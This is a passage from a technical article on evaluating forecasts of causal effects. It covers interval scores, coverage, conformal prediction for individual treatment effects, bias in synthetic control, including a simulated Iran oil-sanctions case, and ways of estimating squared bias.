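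One proposed safeguard is to measure how much the interval width for the same case varies when the method is run again. Standard methods without random steps score zero. This check would catch Bob, but it would miss a colleague who gave the immediate-recovery forecast to every patient born in the first quarter of the year, because that rule is just as arbitrary but gives the same answer every time. The interval score doesn't depend on how the forecaster chose which patients get that forecast.

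Coverage can also be right on average but wrong nearly everywhere. Suppose a forecaster knows the centre of the distribution of effects in each village and always gives a 95% interval that extends 5 points to either side of it. In half the villages, effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the interval contains practically all of them. In the other half, the standard deviation is 3.04 points, and the interval contains 90%. Overall coverage is 95%, even though the intervals are too wide in the first half and too narrow in the second.

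The average interval score for these forecasts is 12.5. A forecaster who fitted the interval width to each half would score 9.4, mostly by narrowing the needlessly wide intervals in the first half. The better forecaster thus gets the lower score, but no one could tell from 12.5 alone that coverage was uneven.

Finally, a coverage check counts near and far misses alike. Suppose two forecasters each give 100 intervals with a width of 9 points, and each misses five times. One misses by 1 point each time and the other by 20. Both have 95% coverage, but their average interval scores are 11 and 49.

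### What coverage does better

One advantage of coverage is that it has no units, so a researcher can pool intervals for enrolment in percentage points with intervals for income in pesos. Another is that it has a known target. Coverage of 80% for intervals labelled 95% is bad in any field, whereas an average interval score of 12.5 may be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the outcomes were to predict.

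Coverage also shows whether intervals are too narrow or too wide, which the expected score alone cannot show. At the 80% level, the adviser's overconfident report of 2.5 to 5.5 points had an expected score of 10.4, and an overcautious report of −1.1 to 9.1 would have the same score. But the narrow interval contains the true value 48% of the time and the wide one 97%, so coverage would show whether to widen or narrow the interval.

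Researchers can learn more by counting misses above and below the interval separately. Allen and colleagues call an interval forecast unconditionally calibrated only if a share α/2 of outcomes falls above the interval and the same share falls below it. If nearly all the misses lie above the intervals, the forecasts are too low or their upper ends are too close to the centre. This check takes a lot of data, because 100 correct 95% intervals will produce only about five misses, and five misses will all fall on the same side about 6% of the time by chance.

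### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past errors to adjust intervals and guarantee their average coverage. The version that Lei and Candès use starts with any model that estimates the two quantiles at the ends of the interval. For a set of units not used to fit the model, the researcher measures how far each outcome lies outside its estimated interval, counting the distance as negative if the outcome is inside. With 99 such units and a nominal level of 90%, the researcher takes the 90th smallest distance and moves both ends of every new interval outward by that amount, or inward if it is negative. A new unit from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so its outcome falls inside its adjusted interval with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even if the model's quantiles are badly wrong, although the intervals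 may then be very wide.

Coverage is difficult to guarantee for counterfactual outcomes because Y(1) is recorded only for treated units, which may not resemble the rest. Lei and Candès weight each treated unit by the inverse of its chance of treatment. In the earlier grant example, 80% of the families near a school and 20% of those far from one received the grant, so each far recipient would count four times as much as each near one. If no far family had received a grant, the method would return an unlimited interval for far families. The coverage guarantee would still hold, but only because the interval is so wide, as with the forecaster who reports −100 to 100.

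The guarantee assumes that the units are independent draws from one population, that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and that the recorded characteristics include every confounder (strong ignorability). In a randomised experiment where everyone complies, the researcher knows the chances of treatment, and the guarantee holds at any sample size. With observational data, it holds approximately in large samples if the researcher accurately estimates either the chances of treatment or the outcome quantiles.

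The condition about confounders is the hardest to defend. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, replace it with a limit, Γ, on how much hidden factors can change the odds of treatment. If Γ is 2 and a student has a 50% chance of treatment given the recorded characteristics, hidden factors can move that chance only between 33% and 67%. Their wider intervals keep the average coverage guarantee under any confounding within the limit. They also report, for each unit, how large Γ must be before the interval for the effect includes zero. In data on a programme to change students' mindsets, at the 90% level, Γ had to exceed 2 before the interval included zero for 7.2% of students. For about 80% of students, a Γ of 1.05 or less was enough to remove the evidence of a benefit.

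### New units and subgroups

Both outcomes are missing for a new unit. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026) prove in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* that a method assuming only strong ignorability and some chance of either treatment for everyone must have intervals of infinite expected length to guarantee coverage.

For any number, say 50, we can fill in the missing outcomes so that every unit's effect is exactly 50, without changing the recorded data. The completed data may violate ignorability, but if some characteristic such as income is continuous, we can't reliably detect this from any finite sample. A method that is valid in every world that satisfies the conditions must therefore produce intervals that include 50 with probability at least 1 − α. The same is true of every other number, so the intervals' expected length is infinite. With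 α = 0.05, such a method is no more informative than one that gives an unlimited interval 95% of the time.

Methods with useful intervals must assume more. Lei and Candès need to know the chances of treatment or estimate them well. Their guaranteed methods for new units tend to give very wide intervals, so they also offer a shorter version without a guarantee, which predicts the intervals for new units from those for units in the study. Tao and colleagues show how this shorter version can fail. Suppose Y(1) and Y(0) are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. Once one of them is observed, the effect has a standard deviation of 1, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 to each side. For a new unit the standard deviation is √2, so an interval of the same width contains the effect only 75.5% of the time, however much data the study has.

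The proposed method reaches the nominal coverage level in large samples if the two outcomes are independent given the recorded characteristics and the size of the noise doesn't depend on those characteristics. In the paper's simulations, it reached that level when the noise in the two outcomes was independent but fell short when the correlation was −0.5, and nobody can check that correlation in real data.

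Even a valid guarantee holds only on average over the population. Lei and Candès acknowledge that it gives little information about a particular patient, and that no method can guarantee coverage for every type of patient without modelling assumptions. In their simulations, coverage was only mildly uneven. They sorted new units into ten groups by how noisy the outcome was, and two of the three versions of their method kept coverage near 95% in every group, while the coverage of a popular Bayesian method fell as the noise grew. But they had set Y(0) to zero for everyone, so the intervals had to account for uncertainty in only one outcome.

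In a harder test, Delbianco and Tohmé (2026, *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects*) simulated 4,000 units with 20 characteristics, only three of which mattered, and let individual effects vary more in some regions than in others. They checked 90% intervals for new units in 50 overlapping subgroups, each containing a tenth of the population.

| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage in worst subgroup | Average width of finite intervals |
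|---|---|---|---|
| Causal forest interval for the conditional average | 22% | 13% | 2.0 |
| Lei and Candès, shorter version | 87% | 58% | 11.3 |
| Conformal meta-learner | 94.5% | 62% | 15.7 |
| Same adjustment for all units | 98% | 87% | 18.6 |
| Localised adjustment | 99% | 98% | 18.2 |

Alaa, Ahmad and van der Laan's conformal meta-learner would comfortably pass an ordinary coverage check, yet its intervals missed more than a third of the effects in its worst subgroup. The localised method sets the interval width for each new unit mainly from the errors of units that are similar in the characteristics that drive differences in effects. It guarantees coverage for units drawn from the new unit's neighbourhood. Coverage for the new unit itself may fall short by an amount that depends on how much the errors differ across that neighbourhood.

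Narrower neighbourhoods reduce that shortfall but contain fewer units. A finite 90% interval for one outcome requires similar units with a combined weight of at least 9, where a unit identical to the new one has a weight of 1. In the simulation, 4.7% of the localised intervals were infinite, rising to 48% with the narrowest neighbourhoods Delbianco and Tohmé tried. They advise reading an infinite interval as a sign that there are too few similar units to support a forecast. That is reasonable advice for a user, but infinite intervals always count as hits in a coverage check, and a single one makes the average interval score infinite. Scoring only the finite intervals would reward a method for producing infinite intervals in hard cases. The finite intervals were also too wide, with overall coverage of about 99% at a nominal level of 90%.

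The advantage disappeared in a smaller data set, a benchmark that combines the recorded characteristics of 747 infants with simulated outcomes. With only about 70 treated infants available to set the widths, the neighbourhoods had to be so broad that the localised method performed almost the same as the version with one adjustment for everyone.

Small subgroups make the coverage check less reliable, as well as the method. Each simulated run had only about 50 new units per subgroup, so a coverage estimate has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points when true coverage is 90%. Among 50 independent groups of that size, the worst would typically show coverage of about 80% even if every group's true coverage were 90%. Delbianco and Tohmé avoided this by pooling 200 runs before looking for the worst subgroup. A researcher with one real data set can't do that, so the worst subgroup will typically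 look worse than it is.

*Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026) extends the theory to more than two treatments. It proves that, under its assumptions, the error in coverage given a unit's characteristics shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but this does not bound the error for a sample of any particular size.

### Splitting the average interval score

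Checking subgroups requires someone to choose them. Allen and colleagues instead group forecasts by the intervals themselves. A forecaster is conditionally calibrated in their sense if, among all the cases with an 80% interval from 1 to 7, 10% of the outcomes lie below 1 and 10% lie above 7, and the same is true of every other interval the forecaster issues. To measure departures from this, they split the average interval score into three parts:

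average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score of the best single interval for all cases, so it doesn't depend on the forecaster. To get the other parts, we replace each interval with the one the outcomes justify, given what the forecaster said. Miscalibration is how much this correction improves the score. Discrimination is how much better the corrected intervals score than the single interval, so it measures the useful information in the forecasts.

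Most intervals occur only once in a data set, so the corrected intervals have to be estimated. Allen and colleagues use a regression that assumes only that higher intervals tend to go with higher outcomes. It needs about 500 forecasts to give reasonable estimates. It also can't order two intervals if one lies inside the other, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of forecasts when a data set has many such pairs.

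The test of the method used 1,000 simulated cases. Each outcome came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean varied from case to case, also with a standard deviation of 1. All intervals had a nominal level of 90%.

| Forecaster | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the mean in each case | 88% | 3.29 | 4.23 |
| Averages the correct distribution with one shifted by 1 | 89% | 3.68 | 4.56 |
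| Ignores the mean and always gives the same interval | 91% | 4.65 | 5.92 |
| Shifts the mean up or down by 1 at random | 73% | 3.29 | 6.55 |
| Ignores the mean or reverses its sign, at random | 73% | 3.95 | 10.46 |
| Reverses the sign of the mean | 56% | 3.29 | 14.55 |

Coverage can't distinguish the first three forecasters. The forecaster who always gives the same interval has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so the score of 5.92 is all uncertainty. The forecaster who knows the mean is also calibrated, and scores better because of discrimination. The second forecaster in the table has the right coverage overall but is not conditionally calibrated, so part of the score is due to miscalibration. The two forecasters with 73% coverage have very different scores.

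The last row shows a limitation of the regression, which assumes that higher intervals go with higher outcomes. Because this forecaster's signs are reversed, the regression treats the forecasts as uninformative and attributes the whole excess over 5.92 to miscalibration. But a user who noticed the reversal could recover everything the forecaster knows about the mean. The authors think such reversals are unlikely in practice.

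Allen and colleagues then compared eight prediction methods on three real data sets. Coverage was between 87% and 91% in every case, close to the nominal 90%. On STAR, with 433 test cases, most of the methods still scored worse than a single constant interval would have. That sample is slightly too small for the regression, but the comparison with the constant interval doesn't depend on the regression. The constant interval had a small advantage because its endpoints came from the same outcomes it was scored on.

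The largest data set had 8,190 test cases and covered the number of comments on Facebook posts. The table shows six of the eight methods. The "local" versions let the interval's width vary with the difficulty of the case. The average miss is the average distance by which outcomes fall outside the interval, counting outcomes inside it as zero. It follows from the other two columns, since the interval score adds 20 for each unit of distance at the 90% level.

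| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average miss | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile neural network | 89% | 1.57 | 0.14 | 4.34 |
| Same, with conformal adjustment | 90% | 1.11 | 0.25 | 6.17 |
| Local random forests | 90% | 1.62 | 0.30 | 7.56 |
| Local ridge regression | 90% | 3.46 | 0.25 | 8.41 |
| Random forests | 91% | 1.87 | 0.37 | 9.26 |
| Ridge regression | 90% | 3.72 | 0.44 | 12.59 |

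A researcher who required 90% coverage and then chose the narrowest intervals would pick the conformally adjusted network, whose score is 42% worse than the unadjusted network's. Local ridge regression beats ordinary random forests although its intervals are nearly twice as wide. For local random forests, the split shows high discrimination and high miscalibration, which means that the forecasts carry a lot of information and that correcting the intervals could make them much better.

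### Plotting width against misses

The columns for width and average miss give the two axes of the interval-score ROC curve, which Milanesi and colleagues introduced in July 2026. It is named after the receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows how a yes-or-no classifier trades false alarms against correct detections as its threshold changes. Here the forecaster's intervals vary from very wide to a single value, and each setting gives one point on the curve. The average interval score is the average width plus 2/α times the average miss, so points with the same score lie on a line of slope −α/2. The best setting for a given nominal level is where the lowest such line touches the curve.

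The Facebook figures show how to read the plot, although they give only one point for each method. The unadjusted network has narrower intervals and smaller misses than local random forests, so it scores better whatever the penalty for missing. The adjusted network's intervals are 0.46 narrower than the unadjusted network's but miss by about 0.11 more on average, so they would score better only if the penalty per unit of miss were less than about 4. The penalty is 4 at the 50% level and 20 at the 90% level.

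Milanesi and colleagues prove that no forecaster's curve can fall below that of a forecaster who knows the true distribution, and that this ideal curve is convex. Other forecasters can match it without being calibrated. In one of their examples, the truth is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecaster uses a Laplace distribution with the same centre but heavier tails. The forecaster's 95% interval extends 3.0 to each side and contains 99.7% of outcomes. The two curves are still identical, because both forecasters can produce every interval around the same centre and differ only in how they label them. The forecaster can correct the coverage by reporting the 86% interval whenever someone asks for 95%. This kind of relabelling can't lower a curve that lies above the ideal one.

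When two forecasters' curves cross, one forecaster is better for narrow intervals and the other for wide ones. Milanesi and colleagues suggest using whichever scores better at the required level. They also join the two curves with a straight segment, which a forecaster can reach by choosing at random between the intervals at its ends. This resembles Bob's trick but gives no false gain, because every point on the segment has the same score at the one level where the segment matters.

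The paper tests the curve only on synthetic examples. Drawing it for human advisers would require each adviser to give intervals at many levels. The curve also averages over all cases, so two forecasters could share a curve even if one's intervals are far too wide in half the villages and too narrow in the other half. The paper suggests drawing separate curves for subgroups but leaves this for future work.

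## Squared bias and how it is estimated

The bias of a point forecast is its average signed error over repetitions of the same task, and it measures how far the forecasts are systematically too high or too low. The true effect stays the same in every repetition, but the ministry randomly selects a new set of villages for its pilot, and the adviser makes a new forecast from the new results. If the true effect is 4 points and the forecasts average 7, the bias is 3 points and the squared bias is 9.

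### The parts of the mean squared error

Let f be the forecast, τ the true effect, and m the average of f over repetitions. The error f − τ is the sum of f − m, which changes from one repetition to the next, and m − τ, which is the bias. Squaring the sum gives

(f − τ)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − τ) + (m − τ)².

The middle term averages zero, because f − m averages zero and m − τ is constant. The average of the first term is the variance of the forecast, so

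mean squared error (MSE) = squared bias + variance.

The adviser's pilot had a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is a variance of 5.5. With a bias of 3 points, the MSE is 9 + 5.5 = 14.5, and its square root, the RMSE, is 3.8 points.

If the target is a realised outcome instead of a fixed effect, the outcome adds noise of its own. Write the outcome as its expected value plus noise with variance σ². As long as the noise is independent of the forecast,

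MSE = squared bias + variance + σ².

*Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features* (2022) splits the test error of machine-learning models into the same three parts. When the third part is large, it can make the first hard to detect in the total error. Suppose the adviser forecasts enrolment in single villages with the same bias and variance as before, and villages vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The RMSE is then 10.7 points, and removing the bias would lower it only to 10.3.

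Gonçalves and Ng (2024), in *Imputation of Counterfactual Outcomes when the Errors are Predictable*, similarly split the error in imputing the outcome a treated unit would have had without treatment. The part that comes from estimating the model shrinks as the data grow, but the part that comes from whatever the model doesn't capture after the intervention remains.

They add that some of this remaining error may be predictable. Suppose successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the last outcome before the intervention was 2 points above the model's prediction. The next outcome will then be 1 point above its own prediction on average. Adding half of the last error to each forecast cuts the noise variance by a quarter. The unadjusted forecast has no bias over all possible histories, but it is 1 point too low on average over the histories that end with this 2-point error. A statement about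 bias therefore has to specify what stays fixed across the repetitions.

### Bias that more data doesn't remove

A causal forecaster may never discover a bias, because nobody observes the counterfactual outcome, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reveal or reduce it. In the earlier grant example, an adviser who takes the 22-point gap between recipients and other families as the effect has a bias of 18 points, since the true effect is 4. With 500 families in each group, the MSE is 324 from squared bias plus 6.6 from variance. With 50,000 in each group, the variance falls to 0.07, but the squared bias is still 324.

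A poor comparison group can have the same result. Synthetic control is a method for cases where only one country or region receives an intervention. The researcher takes a weighted average of untreated units, called donors, with weights chosen to reproduce the treated unit's outcomes before the intervention. After the intervention, this average is used as an estimate of the treated unit's counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened without the intervention.

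Ferman and Pinto (2019), in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit*, prove that the estimate is generally biased if the intervention tends to coincide with unobserved shocks that affect units differently. With a fixed number of donors, the bias remains even as the number of periods before the intervention goes to infinity. This happens because the best-fitting weights must both match the treated unit's response to shared shocks and average out the donors' individual noise.

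Suppose a boom affects the treated region and donor A equally but doesn't affect donor B, so all the weight should go to A. If the boom and each region's own noise have the same variance before the intervention, the best fit still puts a third of the weight on B, because using two donors reduces the noise. If the treated region then introduces its policy during a boom that adds 3 points to outcomes, the synthetic region gains only 2, and the estimated effect is 1 point too high.

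The bias is small if the noise is small. *On the Properties of the Synthetic Control Estimator* (2019) shows that the bias can also vanish if the number of donors grows along with the number of periods. In the example, ten donors of each type would cut the misplaced weight from 33% to 8%, and a hundred of each would cut it to 1%, because the noise then averages out among donors of the right type.

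Adding donors helps less if they all lack something the treated unit has. Spruk (2026), in *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks*, studies the sanctions that cut Iran off from its main oil market and from international payments in 2012. Two years later the world oil price fell by more than half. Oil income averaged 23% of Iran's GDP before the sanctions, but no more than 17% in any of the 19 donor countries, so no weighted average of them could be as dependent on oil as Iran. The best-fitting mix of Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and Kazakhstan had an oil share of only 7%. It still tracked Iran's income closely before 2012, because oil prices and general growth had risen together. Standard synthetic control estimates that the sanctions reduced income per person by 12% in 2012–15 and by a lasting 8% afterwards. Only the first estimate survives an adjustment for oil dependence.

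Spruk then simulated this situation 500 times with a known long-run effect of −0.05 in log income, a loss of about 5%. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

| Method | Bias | RMSE | Share of MSE from squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic control, 19 donors | −0.159 | 0.166 | 92% |
| Synthetic control, 38 donors with the same range of oil shares | −0.124 | 0.131 | 90% |
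| Synthetic control, 19 donors plus two more dependent on oil than Iran | −0.034 | 0.056 | 37% |
| Weights that match Iran's oil share as closely as possible, 19 donors | −0.086 | 0.369 | 5% |
| Regression correction for oil dependence, 19 donors | −0.003 | 0.063 | Under 1% |

With the original 19 donors, the bias was three times the true effect, and 95% intervals that did not account for this bias contained the true effect in only 70% of runs. Two suitable donors reduced the bias far more than 19 additional donors of the original kind.

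The regression correction uses the donors to estimate how much oil dependence mattered, then extrapolates to Iran's level. It is nearly unbiased when income responds to the oil price in proportion to a country's oil share. When Spruk made the response level off at high oil shares, the straight-line extrapolation overcorrected, producing a bias of 0.035 in the opposite direction. This is the third common source of bias, a model that is wrong outside the range of its data.

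A close fit before the intervention is a weak safeguard against bias. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) gives an example with one pre-intervention period, in which the treated unit has an expected outcome of 1 and every donor has an expected outcome of 0. With enough donors, some will have outcomes near 1 in that period by chance, and a weighted average of donors can match the treated unit perfectly. The donors' expected outcome is still 0 after the intervention, so the estimated effect is 1 unit too high on average.

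In simulations based on Alaska's yearly cash dividend to residents, Pickett and colleagues ranked nine methods by how well they fitted the earlier data and by how small their error was afterwards. The best-fitting method's most common error rank was first, but its third most common rank was last. The second-best-fitting method ranked first on error more often.

### Estimating squared bias from repetitions

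Simulations provide repeated data sets for which the truth is known. For example, *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition between methods that used 100 simulated data sets for each of 77 scenarios.

The obvious estimate of squared bias from R independent repetitions is the square of the mean error. This estimate is too high on average because the mean error also varies by chance. If each error has variance σ², the mean of R errors has variance σ²/R, so the expected value of its square is the squared bias plus σ²/R. With no bias, a variance of 4 and 20 repetitions, the estimate averages 0.2 instead of 0.

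The correction is to subtract this excess:

estimated squared bias = (mean error)² − s²/R,

where s² is the sample variance of the errors, calculated with R − 1 in the denominator. If the mean error is 0.7 and s² is 4, the estimate is 0.49 − 0.2 = 0.29. That is weak evidence of bias, since with normal errors and no bias the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.29 around zero.

The corrected estimate can be negative. In this example, it would be negative about two-thirds of the time if there were no bias. A researcher who averages over many questions should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring back about half of the excess.

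*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) estimates squared bias differently, by subtracting an unbiased estimate of the variance from the MSE. When the truth is known, this gives exactly the same number. Two repetitions are enough in principle. In the paper's main experiments, each repetition used half of the training data, and averaging over several random splits made the variance estimate more stable.

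A researcher can also avoid estimating the variance by dividing the repetitions into two independent groups and multiplying their mean errors. The chance errors in the two groups are independent, so the product equals the squared bias on average. *Unbiased least squares regression via averaged stochastic gradient descent* (2024) uses two independent copies of an estimate in this way. *Pushing beyond the memory barrier in propagation algorithms with randomization* (2026) derives the variance of such a product, which is σ⁴/R² + 2b²σ²/R for a bias of b and R repetitions in each group. With no bias and two groups of ten, the standard deviation is 0.4, so subtracting s²/R gives a more precise estimate from the same 20 repetitions.

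All these estimates need independent repetitions. If the errors have a variance of 4, and a correlation of 0.3 because the repetitions share some data, the corrected estimate averages 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 even when there is no bias.

### Why one history isn't enough

In the real world we observe only one repetition, and the formula for s² needs at least two errors, so we can't separate bias from variance. If a forecast of an effect was 3 points too high, the method may have a bias of 3 and no variance, no bias and a standard deviation of 3, or some combination of the two.

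Running the method again on the same data doesn't solve this. Twenty runs with different random numbers, or twenty answers from the same adviser, show only how much the method varies when its evidence stays the same. If the pilot included unusually responsive villages, all twenty forecasts will be too high, and the researcher will mistake the effect of an unlucky sample for bias.

An average over only a few repetitions can mislead, as an example from climate research shows. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, compared fast approximations of climate models, which predict the climate under a given path of emissions. A popular benchmark treats the average of three simulated histories for each path as the truth. On that benchmark, a simple linear method predicted local rainfall better than the neural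 networks. When Lütjens and colleagues used averages of 50 histories from another climate model, a neural network predicted rainfall better, although the linear method still predicted temperature better. They attribute the linear method's advantage on rainfall partly to natural fluctuations, which the neural networks had learned as if they were effects of emissions.

Researchers with only one real history often use other units in place of repetitions. In a placebo test for synthetic control, they pretend that each donor in turn received the intervention and record the estimated effect, which should be zero. Deviations from zero are informative about the treated unit's error only if its bias is similar to the donors'. In Spruk's simulations, they didn't reflect the bias due to Iran's dependence on oil, because the donors weren't similarly dependent.

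### When the reference is itself an estimate

Because a trial's result is only an estimate, it is unclear, as Dorie and colleagues point out, whether a forecast is "close enough" to it. For squared error, there is a simple correction. Let the trial's estimate be τ + u, where u averages zero and has a standard deviation equal to the trial's standard error. If u is independent of the forecast's error, then on average

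(forecast − trial estimate)² = (forecast − true effect)² + (standard error)².

Subtracting the trial's squared standard error from the squared gap between the forecast and the trial's estimate gives an unbiased estimate of the squared forecast error. If an adviser forecasts 4 points and a trial with a standard error of 2.3 finds 8, the corrected figure is 16 − 5.3 = 10.7. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 37 trials of job-training programmes. The corrected figure still includes the forecast's own variance, so a researcher who wants squared bias has to subtract that variance too.

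The corrected figure for a single question is almost useless because, in this example, it would have a standard deviation of about 7.7 even for a perfect forecast. Averaging over 30 independent trials reduces that to 1.4, so an MSE below about 3 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

The correction fails if the forecast and the reference share errors. In the extreme case, an adviser reads the trial's result and repeats it as a forecast. The difference is then zero, so the corrected figure is −5.5, but the true MSE is +5.5. Meteorologists face a milder version when they check forecasts against an "analysis", a reconstruction of the weather that relies partly on a forecasting model. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) notes that forecast errors and analysis errors are then positively correlated, which makes the forecasts look better than they are.

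The correction also fails if the reference is biased. If many of the families without the grant drop out of a trial, and this makes its estimates 3 points too high on average, a perfect forecaster will have a corrected MSE of 9. If the standard errors are too small, for instance because the researcher ignored the correlation between children in the same village, the correction removes only part of the noise.

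Subtracting the squared standard error works only for squared error, and other scores need a model of the errors in the reference. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) describes a general correction for proper scoring rules that Ferro published in 2017, and proposes another with the same average and less variance. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) applies Ferro's method to forecasts of record heat. It treats each of two reference data sets in turn as the truth, to cover the case where it is unknown which is more accurate.

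The correction subtracts the same amount from every forecaster's squared error, so it isn't needed to compare two forecasters. If one forecasts 4 and the other 6 for the trial that found 8, their squared errors differ by 12 with or without it. *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data* (2022) uses this to compare models of individual effects, where each person's reference value is very noisy. In a trial with equal chances of treatment, the reference is twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one, which averages to the true effect. If 79% of families with a grant enrol their children and 75% without one do, each family's reference value is 200, −200 or 0 points. The average is 4, but the standard deviation is about 175. The noise cancels on average when two models are compared, but ranking them reliably still requires very many people.

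### Pooled bias and bias within each question

Suppose a forecaster has an average error of +1 on one question and −1 on another. The pooled bias is 0, so the pooled squared bias is also 0. Squaring each question's bias before averaging gives 1. In general, the average of the squared per-question biases equals the pooled squared bias plus the variance of the bias across questions.

*Task-specific experimental design for treatment effect estimation* (2023) gives formulas of both kinds for subgroups of a population. If a ministry must fund a programme everywhere or nowhere, it needs only the average effect, so opposite biases for girls and boys don't matter if they cancel. It needs the within-group figure if it can decide separately for each group.

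Pooled bias also depends on how the researcher words the questions. Someone who is too optimistic about every programme will predict gains in enrolment that are too large and changes in dropout that are too negative. These errors have opposite signs and cancel, unless the researcher first recodes every outcome so that higher is better. Recoding does not change the within-question average.

Averaging the naive squared bias over questions does not remove the excess of σ²/R. With five repetitions per question and a variance of 4, the naive squared bias is 0.8 too high for every question, so its average over 1,000 questions is also 0.8 too high. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about variance estimates in tests of language models, where a bias in the estimate for each question remains however many questions there are. The researcher has to subtract s²/R from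 the naive squared bias for each question. The naive pooled figure has almost no excess, because it averages all 5,000 errors before squaring.

Real forecasting studies usually have one forecast per question. Researchers can still estimate pooled bias by treating errors from different questions as repetitions. To separate bias from variance within a question, they need an outside estimate of the variance, such as the forecast's own standard error.

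### RMSE, PEHE and absolute error

Most studies report some other measure of point error than squared bias. The measures reward different forecasts.

| Measure | Calculation | Best point forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | Average the signed errors, then square | Any forecast that is right on average |
| MSE and RMSE | Square each error, then average; RMSE is the square root | Mean |
| PEHE | The same, for the effects on individuals or subgroups | Mean effect given the recorded characteristics |
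| Mean absolute error | Average the sizes of the errors | Median |

Squared bias alone can't rank forecasters, because someone who is 20 points too high half the time and 20 points too low the other half has a squared bias of zero. Dorie and colleagues warn that researchers may unintentionally favour their own method by reporting its bias instead of its RMSE. In Spruk's simulations, matching Iran's oil share as closely as possible nearly halved the bias of synthetic control but more than doubled its RMSE. When Spruk removed the effect of oil from the simulation, the regression correction and ordinary synthetic control were both unbiased, but the correction had an RMSE of 0.058, compared with 0.030 for ordinary synthetic control, because it estimated an unnecessary adjustment.

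PEHE can be large even when the forecast of the average effect is right. If effects differ between villages with a standard deviation of 6 points, a forecaster who correctly gives the average of 4 points for every village has no pooled bias but a PEHE of 6. Part of a PEHE may therefore come from real variation that the forecaster had no information to predict.

The choice between squared and absolute error matters when the distribution is skewed. Suppose a programme raises enrolment by 10 points in 40% of villages and has no effect in the rest. The mean effect is 4 points and the median is 0.

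| Forecast for every village | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 24 | 4.8 |
| 0 points | 40 | 4.0 |

Under absolute error, the best forecast is that the programme does nothing, although it would raise enrolment by 4 points across the region.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows the same problem with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the price and always gave the true mean. Another always forecast 0.05. The first had a much lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but a slightly higher mean absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96. A forecaster with the same knowledge as the first who gave the median had a mean absolute error of 0.86.

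Gneiting concludes that organisers should tell forecasters in advance which measure they will use or whether they want the mean or the median. This is particularly important for a study that combines squared bias with the weighted interval score, which uses the median. In the skewed-programme example, a forecaster who correctly reports a median of 0 would appear to have a bias of −4 points. Such a study should also collect the mean and calculate the bias from it.

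## Judging forecasts by both measures at once

The interval score already penalises bias, because an interval shifted away from the truth misses more often and by a larger margin. Reporting squared bias beside it therefore counts part of the same error twice, and the size of the overlap depends on the width of the intervals.

### What bias adds to the interval score

Suppose the outcome has a standard normal distribution and the forecaster always reports an interval from b − h to b + h. The bias is b and the half-width is h. To find the expected penalty, we need the average distance by which the outcome exceeds a threshold x, counting outcomes below x as zero. That average is

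ψ(x) = φ(x) − x(1 − Φ(x)),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The outcome exceeds the upper end by ψ(h + b) on average and, by symmetry, falls short of the lower end by ψ(h − b). Each unit of distance costs 40 at the 95% level, so

expected 95% score = 2h + 40[ψ(h − b) + ψ(h + b)].

With no bias and h = 1.96, the score is 3.92 + 40 × 2 × 0.00945 = 4.68. With a bias of 1 and the same width, ψ(0.96) is 0.0899 and ψ(2.96) is 0.0004, so the score is 3.92 + 40 × 0.0903 = 7.53. The table adds two more forecasts.

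| Forecast | Bias | Half-width | Coverage | Expected 95% score | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 1.96 | 95% | 4.68 | 0 |
| Shifted | 1 | 1.96 | 83% | 7.53 | 1 |
| Shifted and widened | 1 | 2.65 | 95% | 6.13 | 1 |
| Centred but too wide | 0 | 3.05 | 99.8% | 6.13 | 0 |

The ideal forecast and the shifted and widened forecast have the same coverage but different interval scores. The shifted and widened forecast has the same interval score as the forecast that is centred but too wide, but these two differ in squared bias.

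A researcher could use coverage and the interval score to tell all four rows apart, but not to determine why a forecast with 95% coverage scored 6.13. Intervals that are too wide in some cases and too narrow in others can produce the same two numbers, as can a forecaster with less information. Squared bias shows whether a biased centre is the cause.

A forecaster who can't correct the centre of an interval can still get the best expected interval score for that centre by widening the interval until its coverage is right, with a 5% probability of a miss. The reasoning is the same as for a single end. Widening the interval doesn't change the bias.

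Spruk adds an allowance for bias to 95% intervals for synthetic control, which widens them. Without the allowance, coverage for 2012–15 was 87% in the worst of eight simulated designs. A moderate allowance raised the lowest coverage to 94%, and one twice as large raised it to 99%. Neither allowance changed the point estimates, so their squared bias stayed the same.

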